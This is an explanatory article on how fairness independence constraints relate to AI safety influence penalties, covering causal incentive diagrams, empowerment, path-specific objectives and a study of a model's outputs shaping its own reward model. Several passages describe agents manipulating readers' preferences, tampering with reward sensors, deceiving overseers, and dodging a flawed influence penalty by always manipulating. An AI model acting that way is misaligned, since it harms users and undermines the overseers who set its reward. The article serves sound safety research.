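# What fairness constraints teach about penalizing an AI agent's influence on protected variables

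## What are independence constraints and influence penalties?

An independence constraint requires that automated decisions, taken together, carry no information about some attribute of the people they concern, such as race or sex. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, which studies discrimination by automated systems, have trained models under such constraints since at least 2009. An influence penalty applies to an AI agent that acts repeatedly in an environment. It discourages the agent from changing a chosen part of that environment, such as the mechanism that computes its reward or the opinions of the people it serves. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because changing those things can be the easiest way for an agent to collect more reward.

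Independence constraints and influence penalties are both meant to remove a link between a decision and a variable, but the link runs in opposite directions. In lending, the concern is that an applicant's race will affect the decision, which cannot itself change the applicant's race. With an AI agent, the concern is that its actions will change its reward mechanism. Fairness researchers have a longer record of proofs, experiments and disappointing results, but how much of it applies to agents depends on exactly what each kind of constraint or penalty requires.

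### Independence, separation and sufficiency

A lender, for example, sees a loan applicant's features X, such as income and credit history, and issues a decision Ŷ, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The true outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. The protected attribute G is the applicant's group, a or b. Here are invented counts for 100 applicants from each group.

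| | Group a, would repay | Group a, would default | Group b, would repay | Group b, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Refused | 10 | 40 | 4 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

A real lender could not fill in the row for refused applicants, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid. The missing data doesn't matter for defining terms.

In *Classification*, a chapter of their fairness textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce the dozens of fairness criteria in the literature to essentially three: independence, separation and sufficiency. Each requires some statistic to be equal across groups.

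Independence requires the same approval rate in every group. This is written Ŷ ⊥ G, where ⊥ means "is independent of", or equivalently P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b), where the bar means "given". The lender approves 50% of group a and 32% of group b, so independence fails. Many authors call this criterion demographic parity, and *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists several other names for it. One looser version allows a ratio of approval rates as low as 0.8, a threshold familiar from American disputes over discriminatory impact; the lender's ratio is 0.64. Another limits the mutual information between G and Ŷ, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other and is zero exactly when the two are independent. For the table, it is about 0.024 bits. That looks negligible even though the approval rates differ by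 18 percentage points, so mutual information should be reported alongside the rates.

A lender can satisfy independence and still behave badly. It could approve the same share of applicants in groups a and b, but choose carefully in group a and at random in group b. Borrowers in group b would then default more often, and the group would acquire a poor record because of the lender's carelessness. Equal rates are also sometimes the wrong goal. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinicians have no use for equal rates of predicted illness in men and women if the illness is more common in one sex.

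Separation, also called equalized odds, requires predictions to be independent of group only among people with the same true outcome (Ŷ ⊥ G | Y). The lender approves 40 of the 50 good borrowers in group a and 16 of the 20 in group b, or 80% of each. It also approves 20% of the would-be defaulters in each group (10 of 50 in group a and 16 of 80 in group b). So separation holds exactly, and both groups face the same error rates. Using separation means treating Y as a measure of who deserves a loan, so any flaw in Y carries over. If people in group b default more often because past lenders charged them more, equal error rates do not correct that injustice.

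Sufficiency reverses the roles of decision and outcome, requiring the outcome to be independent of group given the decision, Y ⊥ G | Ŷ. Among approved applicants, 80% in group a would repay (40 of 50) but only 50% in group b (16 of 32). Among refused applicants, the figures are 20% and about 6%. Sufficiency fails because these rates differ between the groups. For yes-or-no decisions like these, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) calls sufficiency predictive parity. When the lender issues a score instead, sufficiency is nearly the same as calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group. The two differ only in how the scores are labelled, and a score that satisfies sufficiency becomes calibrated once the lender replaces each value with the repayment rate observed at that value.

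Ordinary training often produces sufficiency without an explicit constraint, because the best possible predictor of Y is calibrated for every group. *Classification* trains an off-the-shelf model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida and finds it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups. But when groups differ in their outcomes, accurate prediction works against independence, so someone has to impose it.

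The lender meets some criteria and fails others because repayment rates in the table differ between the groups. When these rates differ, the criteria generally cannot all hold. European law does not settle which criterion a lender should use. Grazioso and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not specify how to measure it.

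Deleting the protected attribute G from the lender's data rarely works, because other features carry information about G and can act as proxies for it. A home address can reveal a good deal about race. Weak proxies can also be combined, so a long browsing history may identify a person's sex even though no single website would. A model without G can therefore make almost the same decisions using the remaining features. This is why fairness researchers moved from restricting a model's inputs to restricting its outputs.

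Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, turned that restriction into a training problem. They observed that when data contain an unjustified dependency between an attribute and the label, for example because a biased decision process produced the labels, a classifier trained on the data reproduces the dependency. They sought an accurate classifier whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute, and they proposed and empirically tested two methods. For the lender, this means predicting repayment as accurately as possible while keeping approval rates equal across the two groups.

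### Reinforcement learning and the protected component

All of this assumes that a prediction cannot influence the outcome it predicts. *Classification* states this assumption explicitly and adds that real systems often violate it. Reinforcement learning starts from the opposite assumption, that an agent's actions can influence outcomes.

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and reward. At each step t it observes the state s_t of its environment, takes an action a_t and receives a number r_t, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, partly because of what the agent did. The agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions. These symbols are the usual ones and match those of Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

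J(π) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …],

where E stands for the average over chance events and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much distant rewards count.

As another example, suppose a news site's recommender shows a reader ten articles a day and earns one point of reward per click. The ordinary part of the state, S, includes the day's articles and the hour. The protected component, Z, is the reader's preferences. In this example, whose numbers are again invented, the reader starts with broad tastes and clicks on 4 articles in a varied selection, but only 3 when all ten cover the same scandal. Ten days of scandal coverage narrow the reader's tastes, and from then on the reader clicks on 7 of every ten scandal articles.

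Over 100 days, with γ = 1, variety brings 400 clicks and scandal brings 660, with 30 in the first ten days and 630 in the other ninety. The reward function does not include preferences, yet a return-maximizing agent that learns this pattern will change them, because doing so brings more clicks in the long run. Over the first ten days, variety brings 40 clicks to scandal's 30, and scandal does not take the lead until day 14.

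In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe the same danger of a recommender doing well by making its users more predictable. They explain why the designer cannot solve this by writing a better reward. There may be no defensible ranking of a person's political views from better to worse, and rewarding the agent when users hold the "right" ones would be designing it to manipulate them. They call a part of the state "delicate" when it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action.

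The reward function and a human overseer's judgment are also protected components, and they matter as much as the reader's tastes. The reward function has to exist physically, in a sensor or a file, so an agent could tamper with it. For example, an agent that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. If a person's approval determines the reward, the agent can gain by deceiving or pressuring that person.

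The arithmetic is clear, but it is much less clear how often real systems benefit in this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews a live video recommender whose engineers assumed that recommendations change users over time. One change to its training nearly tripled the nominations of videos from outside the historically top ranks, and a further change raised watch time by 0.85%. But the engineers did not separately test whether changing users contributed to these gains, so the gains are not evidence that users' preferences changed.

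Language models provide more direct evidence that a system can affect what later trains it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for fitting these models to people's preferences, the model writes several answers to a prompt and annotators mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the first model then trains to score well with it. The reward thus depends partly on answers the model itself wrote.

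In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) exploited that loop by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that used the word "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 stood in for the annotators. It had no bias toward the word, and when two answers had similar content it picked the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Even so, only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of the comparisons, while only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. A survey of human annotators found a similar imbalance. The reward model learned from these comparisons to favour the word, and training Qwen2.5-7B against it raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

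Part of that rise does not depend on a distorted reward. When the researchers used four outside reward models that scored keyword-free answers higher, and kept only the best-scoring of up to 16 answers, the word still spread because the good answers happened to contain it. They ran a cleaner test of influence through the feedback on two other models, which had no built-in tie between quality and keyword. After training with reward models built on the tampered comparisons, these models' keyword rates rose from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0%, a real but far smaller effect. The researchers also created the original tie on purpose and leave open whether it would arise in normal training. They distinguish their case from reward tampering, where a system manipulates the reward process in order to score higher. Their experiments show that a model's outputs can change its reward function,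 but they do not show a model doing this to get more reward.

### Penalties, removed incentives and hard limits

A designer who wants the recommender to leave the reader's preferences alone can penalize any change in Z, remove the agent's incentive to change Z, or forbid changes in Z beyond a fixed limit. People easily confuse these three methods, which can produce different behaviour in the same agent.

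With a penalty, the agent maximizes

J(π) − λ · D(π),

its expected return minus λ times its measured influence on Z. D(π) is a number for how far the policy moves Z, and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets the price of a unit of movement. Say the designer's measure puts the narrowing of the reader's tastes at 20 units and the effect of variety at zero. Scandal gains 260 clicks, so the agent gives it up once λ exceeds 13. Below 13 it goes ahead in full. The designer has to guess that number without knowing the gain, and the gain grows with time: over 200 days it is 560 clicks and the threshold becomes 28. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a common variant that subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step. There a lasting change goes on costing the agent for as long as it lasts, provided the comparison runs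 from the starting point.

The idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which credits an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". The paper suggested an "impact regularizer", a penalty on change to the environment as a whole, to stop a robot from knocking over a vase on its way across the room. It noted that penalizing distance from the starting state would make the agent resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. In the news example, the agent would try to keep a reader from developing a new interest. The paper therefore proposed comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened under a passive policy. A policy used for comparison in this way is now called a baseline policy.

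The same paper has a proposal headed "Penalize Influence", which instead penalizes the agent's capacity to affect its surroundings, whether or not the agent uses it. The proposal's candidate measure is empowerment, the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions and its future state. Fairness researchers also use mutual information, to measure dependence on a protected attribute. Amodei and colleagues showed that empowerment can measure influence badly. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of influence, while a bystander writing down everything the agent does drives the measure to its maximum.

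Two of their suggestions for preventing reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward function, come closer to protecting a particular Z. One penalizes mutual information between the agent and part of its environment, so that the agent cannot learn how its reward arises. The other, "variable indifference", would have the agent maximize reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate people. They present both as preliminary ideas, without experiments.

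Variable indifference leads to the design that removes an agent's instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive over a variable when it can change its expected return through that variable. Farquhar and colleagues remove it with a path-specific objective, which credits the agent only for effects that do not pass through Z. For the recommender, this means scoring the scandal plan as though the reader's tastes had stayed broad. The plan then scores 3 clicks a day, or 300 over the whole period, so the agent chooses variety, which scores 400. However, the objective does not penalize changes in preferences. If a reader with broad tastes clicked on 5 scandal stories a day, the same agent would serve scandal for the immediate clicks, and the reader's tastes would narrow anyway. A penalty with a large enough λ would prevent this.

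A hard limit restricts influence regardless of how much reward it would bring. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one for systems that shape people's preferences. It sets a total budget B for how far preferences may diverge from their course under a baseline policy, and caps the shift in any single step. If the full narrowing measures 20 units, a budget of 5 rules it out whether it would bring 260 extra clicks or a million. The agent may still use up the 5 units if that increases its reward, and only a budget of zero forbids influence altogether. In its broad sense, the term influence penalty also covers this design, since it too acts on measured change in Z. The design still needs a way to measure preferences, which are not directly visible. As a fallback, the paper proposes comparing the choices that different preferences would produce in one fixed situation, such as what the reader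 would click on if shown the same front page.

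## Are the two kinds of constraint mathematically the same?

A limit on influence can be mathematically identical to an independence constraint, but only under one definition of influence, and only if something other than a person's race or sex serves as the group variable. Several other measures of influence seem just as close to the fairness criteria but behave differently.

The two constraints differ in causal direction. The protected attribute G is a possible cause of the lender's decision, while the protected component Z is among the effects of the agent's decision. The independence formula can't express this difference because it is symmetric. Ŷ ⊥ G and G ⊥ Ŷ are the same statement, and frequencies alone don't show which variable came first. Comparing the two constraints therefore requires a notation that records causes as well as frequencies.

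### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses both directions with causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it is trying to maximize, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a structure or utility node marks a direct cause, while an arrow into the decision node marks something the agent observes before choosing. The agent's policy, which the diagram does not specify, determines how it chooses. If the modeller also specifies how each variable depends on its causes, they can work out what would have happened if some variable had taken a different value.

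The paper allows only one decision per diagram, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so a single node can represent a recommender's article choices over a hundred days.

Two examples run through the paper, one from each field. In the fairness example, a university's model predicts applicants' grades and aims for accuracy. The main chain of causes is

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy.

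The predictor sees an applicant's high school and gender but not race, and its predicted grade also feeds into accuracy. In this imaginary cohort, gender has no bearing on grades. In the safety example, a recommender chooses posts to maximize clicks, and the chain is

posts → influenced opinions → clicks,

with a second arrow straight from posts to clicks. The user's original opinions also shape the influenced ones, and the recommender sees a model of those original opinions.

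### Response incentives and counterfactual fairness

A variable has a response incentive when every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that in some circumstances a forced change in the variable would change the decision. This can happen only if the variable affects something the agent observes and that observation helps the agent score well.

Everitt and colleagues give a test for this that needs only the diagram. The first step is to delete every arrow into the decision that comes from a useless observation. An observation is useless if, given the agent's other observations and its decision, it has no statistical connection with any utility the decision can affect. The diagram admits a response incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path from that variable to the decision remains. "Admits" means that some choice of numbers for the model would produce the incentive, though the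 actual numbers may not. If no path remains, no model with the original diagram's arrows has the incentive.

In the grade example, gender is uninformative about grades, so the arrow from gender to the prediction disappears. The arrow from high school stays, and race affects which high school a student attends. The predictor can therefore have an incentive to respond to race, with high school as a proxy, even though race is not one of its inputs. Gender is an input, but the predictor has no incentive to respond to it. Removing high school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race.

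The response incentive is linked to counterfactual fairness, a causal definition of fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair if changing a person's protected attribute, along with everything that follows from the change, would leave the probability of each decision unchanged. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. Without a response incentive, then, at least one optimal policy is fair, but others may not be. An optimal grade predictor could still use gender, for instance to choose between two predictions that score equally well.

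Counterfactual fairness is not the same as independence, however. It follows from the definitions that a counterfactually fair decision is also independent of the attribute, provided nothing else influences both the attribute and the decision. The reverse fails because independence compares whole populations and can miss differences in how a lender treats each person. Suppose half of each group lives in the north and half in the south, and the lender approves only northerners from group a and southerners from group b. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so independence holds, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group.

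### Instrumental control incentives

For variables downstream of the decision, Everitt and colleagues use the instrumental control incentive. Let U be the agent's utility, X the variable of interest and d an alternative decision. Then U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else went on as under the agent's actual policy. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d makes the expected value of U_{X_d} differ from that of U.

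The news recommender gets 660 clicks by serving scandal, but it would get only 300 if the reader kept the broad tastes that serving variety would have preserved. Because the two figures differ, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's tastes.

The graphical test for this incentive is simpler than the test for response incentives. A diagram admits this incentive on X exactly when there is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. In the paper's recommender example, influenced opinions lie on such a path, but original opinions don't, because the choice of posts can't change what the user thought beforehand.

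The requirement that the agent be able to influence the variable was new. In an earlier account of the same ideas, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that previous definitions counted anything the agent would benefit from controlling. Under those definitions, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

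The control incentive is not independence with the arrows reversed, although the two incentives look symmetrical, one concerning arrows into the decision and the other arrows out of it. Independence depends on whether a lender's approval rates are equal across groups, regardless of what the lender gains from them, whereas a control incentive exists only if the agent's utility depends on X. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may change X in a particular way as a side effect, even when the agent has no control incentive on X. An agent can also have a control incentive on a variable without influencing it. For example, a recommender might leave its readers' opinions alone because annoying readers would lose it clicks.

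### Treating the policy as the group

The control incentive concerns what an agent can gain through Z, so a counterpart to independence has to start from what happens to Z. The correspondence below is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

Take a trained policy π and a baseline policy π₀. Before each run, toss a fair coin C. On heads (C = 1), run the trained policy, and on tails (C = 0), run the baseline. Begin all runs under the same conditions and record Z. Every run now belongs to a group, namely the policy that produced it, and has a result, Z. By construction,

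P(Z = z | C = 1) = P_π(Z = z),
P(Z = z | C = 0) = P_π₀(Z = z).

The independence condition Z ⊥ C requires the two left-hand sides to be equal for every z, so it holds exactly when Z has the same distribution under the trained policy as under the baseline. This condition has the same form as the lender's condition Ŷ ⊥ G, with the protected component Z in place of the decision Ŷ and the choice of policy C in place of the protected attribute G.

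A published definition of influence already has this form. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose way of evaluating an AI system can change while the system is running. The person's state of mind at step t, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, is θ_t. The baseline is a policy that does nothing at every step, and the distribution of the sequence θ₀, θ₁, … under that policy is called the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution. If Z is this sequence and π₀ is the policy that does nothing, then "the policy does not influence the reward" becomes Z ⊥ C. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, but it does not change the algebra.

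In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 but, as a believer, rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes his ratings as he gives them will always convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. If the system does nothing, his beliefs stay the same. Anyone who watched Bob's beliefs could therefore tell with certainty how the coin landed.

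Carroll and colleagues also count side effects as influence, which they call the most important difference from the control incentive. An agent whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible might unsettle people's preferences, although it gains nothing from doing so. Their definition and the coin both count this as influence, but the instrumental control incentive does not.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a hard constraint of the same kind, under which the agent maximizes the person's ratings using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. Fifteen years earlier, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy had posed a problem of this form for classifiers, maximizing accuracy instead of the person's ratings. Carroll and colleagues warn that their version may be very conservative, because in most of their examples the only optimal policy under it is to do nothing.

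Even after this translation, the two constraints differ in one way. A lender can change the approval rate in either group, so it can satisfy independence by approving both groups at the same rate, whatever that rate is, from zero to 100%. Under the influence constraint, training can't change the distribution of Z under the baseline, and the trained policy has to match it. The easy way to satisfy the constraint is therefore to copy the baseline, and an agent that acts identically in every situation may violate it badly.

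As in fairness, independence is a weak constraint at the level of individuals. Suppose readers left alone are equally likely to drift towards sport or politics. An agent that picks one of the two at random for each reader and steers the reader there leaves the distribution of tastes as it would have been without the agent. Z is independent of the coin even though the agent has determined every reader's tastes.

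### Measuring the violation

Mutual information gives the size of a violation, just as it did for the lender. Let Z be 1 if a reader ends up with narrow tastes and 0 otherwise, and suppose that this happens with probability 0.6 under the trained policy and 0.1 under the baseline. Across all runs the probability is 0.35, and the uncertainty about Z, measured as entropy, is 0.934 bits. For someone who knows the coin, the remaining uncertainty is 0.971 bits on heads and 0.469 on tails, an average of 0.720. The difference,

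I(C; Z) = 0.934 − 0.720 ≈ 0.21 bits,

is what the coin and the reader's tastes reveal about each other. The scale runs from 0, for no influence, to 1 bit, for a case like Bob's. Someone who saw only the tastes and had to guess the coin would be right 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. The lender's figure was about 0.024 bits.

The coin has to be fair for such figures to be comparable. If the trained policy ran in only 1% of cases, the same two probabilities would give about 0.011 bits, a twentieth as much, even though the policy would affect each reader it reached in the same way. Fairness researchers face this problem with small minorities, whose unequal treatment barely affects an average over the whole population. A designer can avoid it by choosing a fair coin, but fairness researchers have no equivalent option because they cannot choose the sizes of the groups.

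Whether Z is a single measurement or a whole history also matters. Suppose half of a site's readers prefer sport, half prefer politics, and under the baseline nobody changes. A trained policy that swaps everyone's preference each night still leaves an even split every morning. Daily surveys that record only the totals would look the same under both policies, but following any one reader for two days would show which policy was running. Carroll and colleagues compare distributions over whole sequences, which detects this difference.

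### Why the agent's own actions are a poor substitute for the coin

A designer might prefer to skip the coin and measure the mutual information between the agent's actions and what happens next to Z. Amodei and colleagues make a similar preliminary suggestion, to penalize mutual information between an agent and part of its environment. But a simple version of the measure has a serious flaw.

I(A_t; Z_{t+1} | s_t) is the information that the agent's action carries about the next value of Z when the current state is already known. If the policy is deterministic, the state fixes the action, so there is no uncertainty about the action for Z to reduce. The quantity is therefore zero, however much the action changes Z.

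Suppose that scandal narrows the tastes of a reader in a given state with probability 0.6, and variety narrows them with probability 0.1. The table compares four policies. The coin column uses "always variety" as the baseline, and the last column gives the agent's empowerment over Z, which is its capacity to influence Z. All figures are in bits.

| Policy | Action and next Z, given the state | Coin and next Z | Empowerment over Z |
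|---|---|---|---|
| Always variety | 0 | 0 | 0.215 |
| Scandal half the time, at random | 0.214 | 0.068 | 0.215 |
| Scandal 99% of the time, at random | 0.008 | 0.210 | 0.215 |
| Always scandal | 0 | 0.214 | 0.215 |

As the agent goes from choosing scandal half the time to choosing it every time, its influence on readers and the coin column both rise, but the action column falls to zero. An agent penalized on the action column could avoid the penalty by always manipulating its readers.

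The measure also fails without the condition on the state. Suppose that half of the readers like sport, half like politics, and nothing the agent does will change their tastes. If the agent gives each reader their preferred subject, its actions correlate perfectly with the readers' next tastes, because existing tastes cause both. The measure is then one full bit, even though the agent has no influence. In terms of the diagrams, the measure does not distinguish responding to a variable from controlling it.

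### Empowerment measures capacity

Empowerment avoids the zero for deterministic policies by setting aside what the agent actually does. In the one-step form given in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), it is

max over p(a) of I(A_t; S_{t+1} | s_t),

where S_{t+1} is what the agent's sensors register next. The maximum runs over every possible way of randomizing among actions, which makes it the capacity of a communication channel from actions to later observations. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the action probabilities that achieve this maximum are not the ones the agent acts by.

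Taking the maximum makes a practical difference. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chose among all 100 with equal probability, its actions would carry about 0.05 nats of information about the result. The best distribution gives half of the weight to the one action with a different effect. Empowerment is therefore 0.69 nats, or one bit, which correctly reflects the two distinct outcomes the agent can produce.

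Researchers can also restrict empowerment to a chosen part of the state. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the components that count. If it selects only Z, empowerment measures the agent's capacity to influence Z. The last column of the table shows this capacity, which is the same in every row because the available actions are the same. Penalizing it would push the agent towards situations in which it could not affect readers' tastes. That may be a sensible precaution, but it would not distinguish an agent that manipulates readers from one that could but doesn't. The nearest equivalent in lending is how much the applicants' features reveal about their group, which limits how far any decision rule could discriminate, and few people would call a lender unfair merely for holding such data.

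The closest published analogue of the coin is the hidden goal in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026). A person's hidden goal determines how they act, and the paper measures the mutual information between the goal and the resulting sequence of states. This mutual information is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever the goal. The paper proves that it can never exceed the person's empowerment, because the goal affects the world only through actions. With the coin in place of the goal, the same argument shows that an agent's measured influence on Z can never exceed its empowerment over the whole sequence of states. An agent with no empowerment would therefore satisfy any constraint of this kind.

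Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that their measure stays the same if someone rewires an interface so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome, because the goal is just as easy to infer from the result. The coin example has the same defect, since mutual information measures how much two policies differ but not whether the change was for better or worse. If the trained policy had narrowed tastes with probability 0.1 and the baseline with probability 0.6, the result would still be 0.21 bits, even though the agent would now be broadening its readers' tastes.

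### Random coins and existing groups

Causal effects are easier to identify when the protected variable is a coin rather than group membership. The lender's unequal approval rates do not show whether membership of group b causes refusals, because family history, for example, can shape both a person's group and their income. Estimating how much of the gap is due to race itself takes a causal model, and people can reasonably disagree about that model.

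Because nothing in the world influences a coin toss, if narrow tastes follow heads 60% of the time and tails 10% of the time, the switch from the baseline to the trained policy caused the difference of 50 percentage points, as in a randomized medical trial. This only works if somebody actually tosses the coin or simulates both policies faithfully. A company that compares people who chose to use its recommender with people who did not has the same problem as the lender, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. Readers who pass articles on to their friends also distort the comparison, since the recommender then reaches people in the baseline group. The measured effect is that of the whole policy, so it doesn't show which action was responsible or whether the agent benefited.

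### Which fairness results can transfer

Z ⊥ C and Ŷ ⊥ G are the same condition, so results that concern only the joint distribution of two variables apply to both. For example, if Z is independent of the coin, so is anything computed from Z alone. An auditor can prove a violation by guessing the coin from Z more often than chance, just as an auditor can by guessing applicants' race from a lender's decisions. As in fairness, a violation may also appear only when measurements are combined. Two measurements of a reader's tastes may each have the same distribution under both policies while their joint distribution differs.

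Some results about how much independence lowers the best achievable score also hold for agents, because they rely only on the fact that a constraint shrinks the set of allowed policies and so can never raise that score. Other results assume that a learner sets each decision directly and can adjust both groups. Their formulas need new proofs for agents, because an agent influences Z only through its environment and the baseline is fixed.

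Separation and sufficiency each involve a third variable, the true outcome Y, which has no equivalent in the coin construction. Theorems about conflicts between fairness criteria therefore don't apply to influence until someone specifies what Y would be. Remedies that change how G is used as an input also have no counterpart. A lender can delete race from its data or set a different threshold for each group, but the agent never observes the coin, and the designer can change what happens to Z only by changing the policy, its objective or the environment.

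## Does removing the incentive to change a protected variable stop the influence?

A path-specific objective gives an AI agent no credit for effects that pass through the protected component Z. This can reduce the agent's influence on Z but does not reliably stop it, much as deleting race from a lender's data rarely keeps race out of its decisions, because proxies remain. Some of the agent's remaining influence comes through proxies and some through side effects, and both have counterparts in lending.

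### Why deleting the attribute fails

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes discrimination based on redundant encoding, in which a decision rule replaces its explicit test for group membership with another test that gives nearly the same answer. The encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists. The paper calls this practice a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the idea of ignoring attributes such as sex or race. Deleting the relevant fields from a man's Facebook profile, for instance, almost surely does not hide that he is gay, because his male friends' preferences help to predict his own. An older example is redlining, in which banks refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour.

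*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls the same idea "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it for the same reason. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written at the American lending company Upstart, reports that lenders now typically also look for and remove features that act as proxies, which makes their predictions worse. For example, the length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age.

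The proxies are also hard to find. Sharma points out that an average measure such as mutual information can miss a feature that reveals the group of only a few people. Suppose groups a and b are the same size, and 2% of group b tick a box on the form while nobody in group a does. The box carries only about 0.01 bits of information about group membership, but everyone who ticks it is certain to be in group b.

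### How the effect returns

Simple arithmetic shows what happens inside a model when the attribute disappears. Suppose a bank's clerks used to set each customer's credit limit Y, in thousands of dollars, by the rule

Y = X + 2G.

X is a savings score, which the bank may legitimately use. G is 1 for customers in group a and 0 for those in group b, so the clerks gave everyone in group a an extra $2,000. Half the customers are in each group. Group a also saves more on average, since X equals G plus random noise with mean zero and variance 0.25.

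The bank now trains a linear model on the old limits. If the model sees both X and G, it recovers the clerks' rule, with weights of 1 and 2. If the bank deletes G first, the least-squares weight on X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. G has a variance of 0.25, so X has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1. The weight is therefore 1/0.5 = 2, and the model becomes

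Ŷ = 0.5 + 2X.

Savings matter no more than before, but their weight in the model has doubled because they help predict who belongs to group a. The groups' average scores differ by 1, so the extra weight gives group a $1,000 more on average, half of the clerks' $2,000 bonus. In this set-up, the share of the bonus that returns equals the squared correlation between X and G. If the noise had a variance of only 0.01, X would almost identify the group and about 96% of the bonus would return.

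Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call this induced discrimination. They define it as a change in the influence of a feature associated with the protected attribute when a new model replaces the original decision process. In their linear example, clerks set interest rates partly by race, and a model trained without race shifts the weight to the applicant's zip code. In tests on synthetic data, they raised the correlation between one feature and the protected attribute from 0 to 1, and that feature's influence increased in a model trained without the attribute.

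The proposed remedy is to keep the protected attribute during training and average it out afterwards. The bank would learn X + 2G and then replace G with its average of 0.5, so that every customer gets X + 1. The weight on savings stays at 1. The gap between the two groups' average limits falls from $3,000 under the clerks to $1,000, compared with $2,000 if the bank trained without G. The remaining $1,000 comes from group a's higher savings, and none of it comes from the clerks' bonus. In the synthetic tests, the remedy kept the feature's influence steady and left a smaller difference between the groups than deletion did.

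Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs can even create a gap between groups where the outcomes contain none. In an example from *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022), men and women pass the final test of a music course at the same rate, but an earlier test fails 10% of the talented women and none of the talented men. A model given only the earlier result predicts a pass rate about 4 percentage points higher for men. If the model is also given gender, it can correct for the biased test, and the average gap disappears. The paper proves that, for training losses such as squared error, where the best prediction is the expected outcome, giving the model the protected attribute removes any incentive to widen the gap between groups.

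Ashurst and colleagues also warn that suppressing one unfair route can push its effect onto a route that looks fair. In another of their examples, human graders value mathematics and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men hold 80% of the mathematics degrees and women hold 80% of the statistics degrees. A model given only the degree scores mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4. These scores contain much of the graders' bias, but an auditor might well accept them because they are based on degrees.

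### Cutting Z out of the objective

For an agent, the unwanted arrow runs from its actions to the protected variable Z. The designer can remove this arrow from the model used to score the agent's actions, but not from the world, because whatever a recommender shows its readers may still affect them.

Farquhar and colleagues begin by dividing the state at each step into the protected component Z and the rest, S. They assume a fixed policy π for the agent's later actions, so that only the current action a remains to be chosen. Then they pick a default action ā and work out how Z would develop after it, a course written Z_ā. Each candidate action gets the return it would bring if S responded to it as usual while Z followed the default course:

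score(a) = E[U_{π, Z_ā, a}].

U is the total return, and the subscripts list what the calculation holds fixed. Training favours the action with the highest score. When the agent then takes that action in the real environment, the action can still affect Z.

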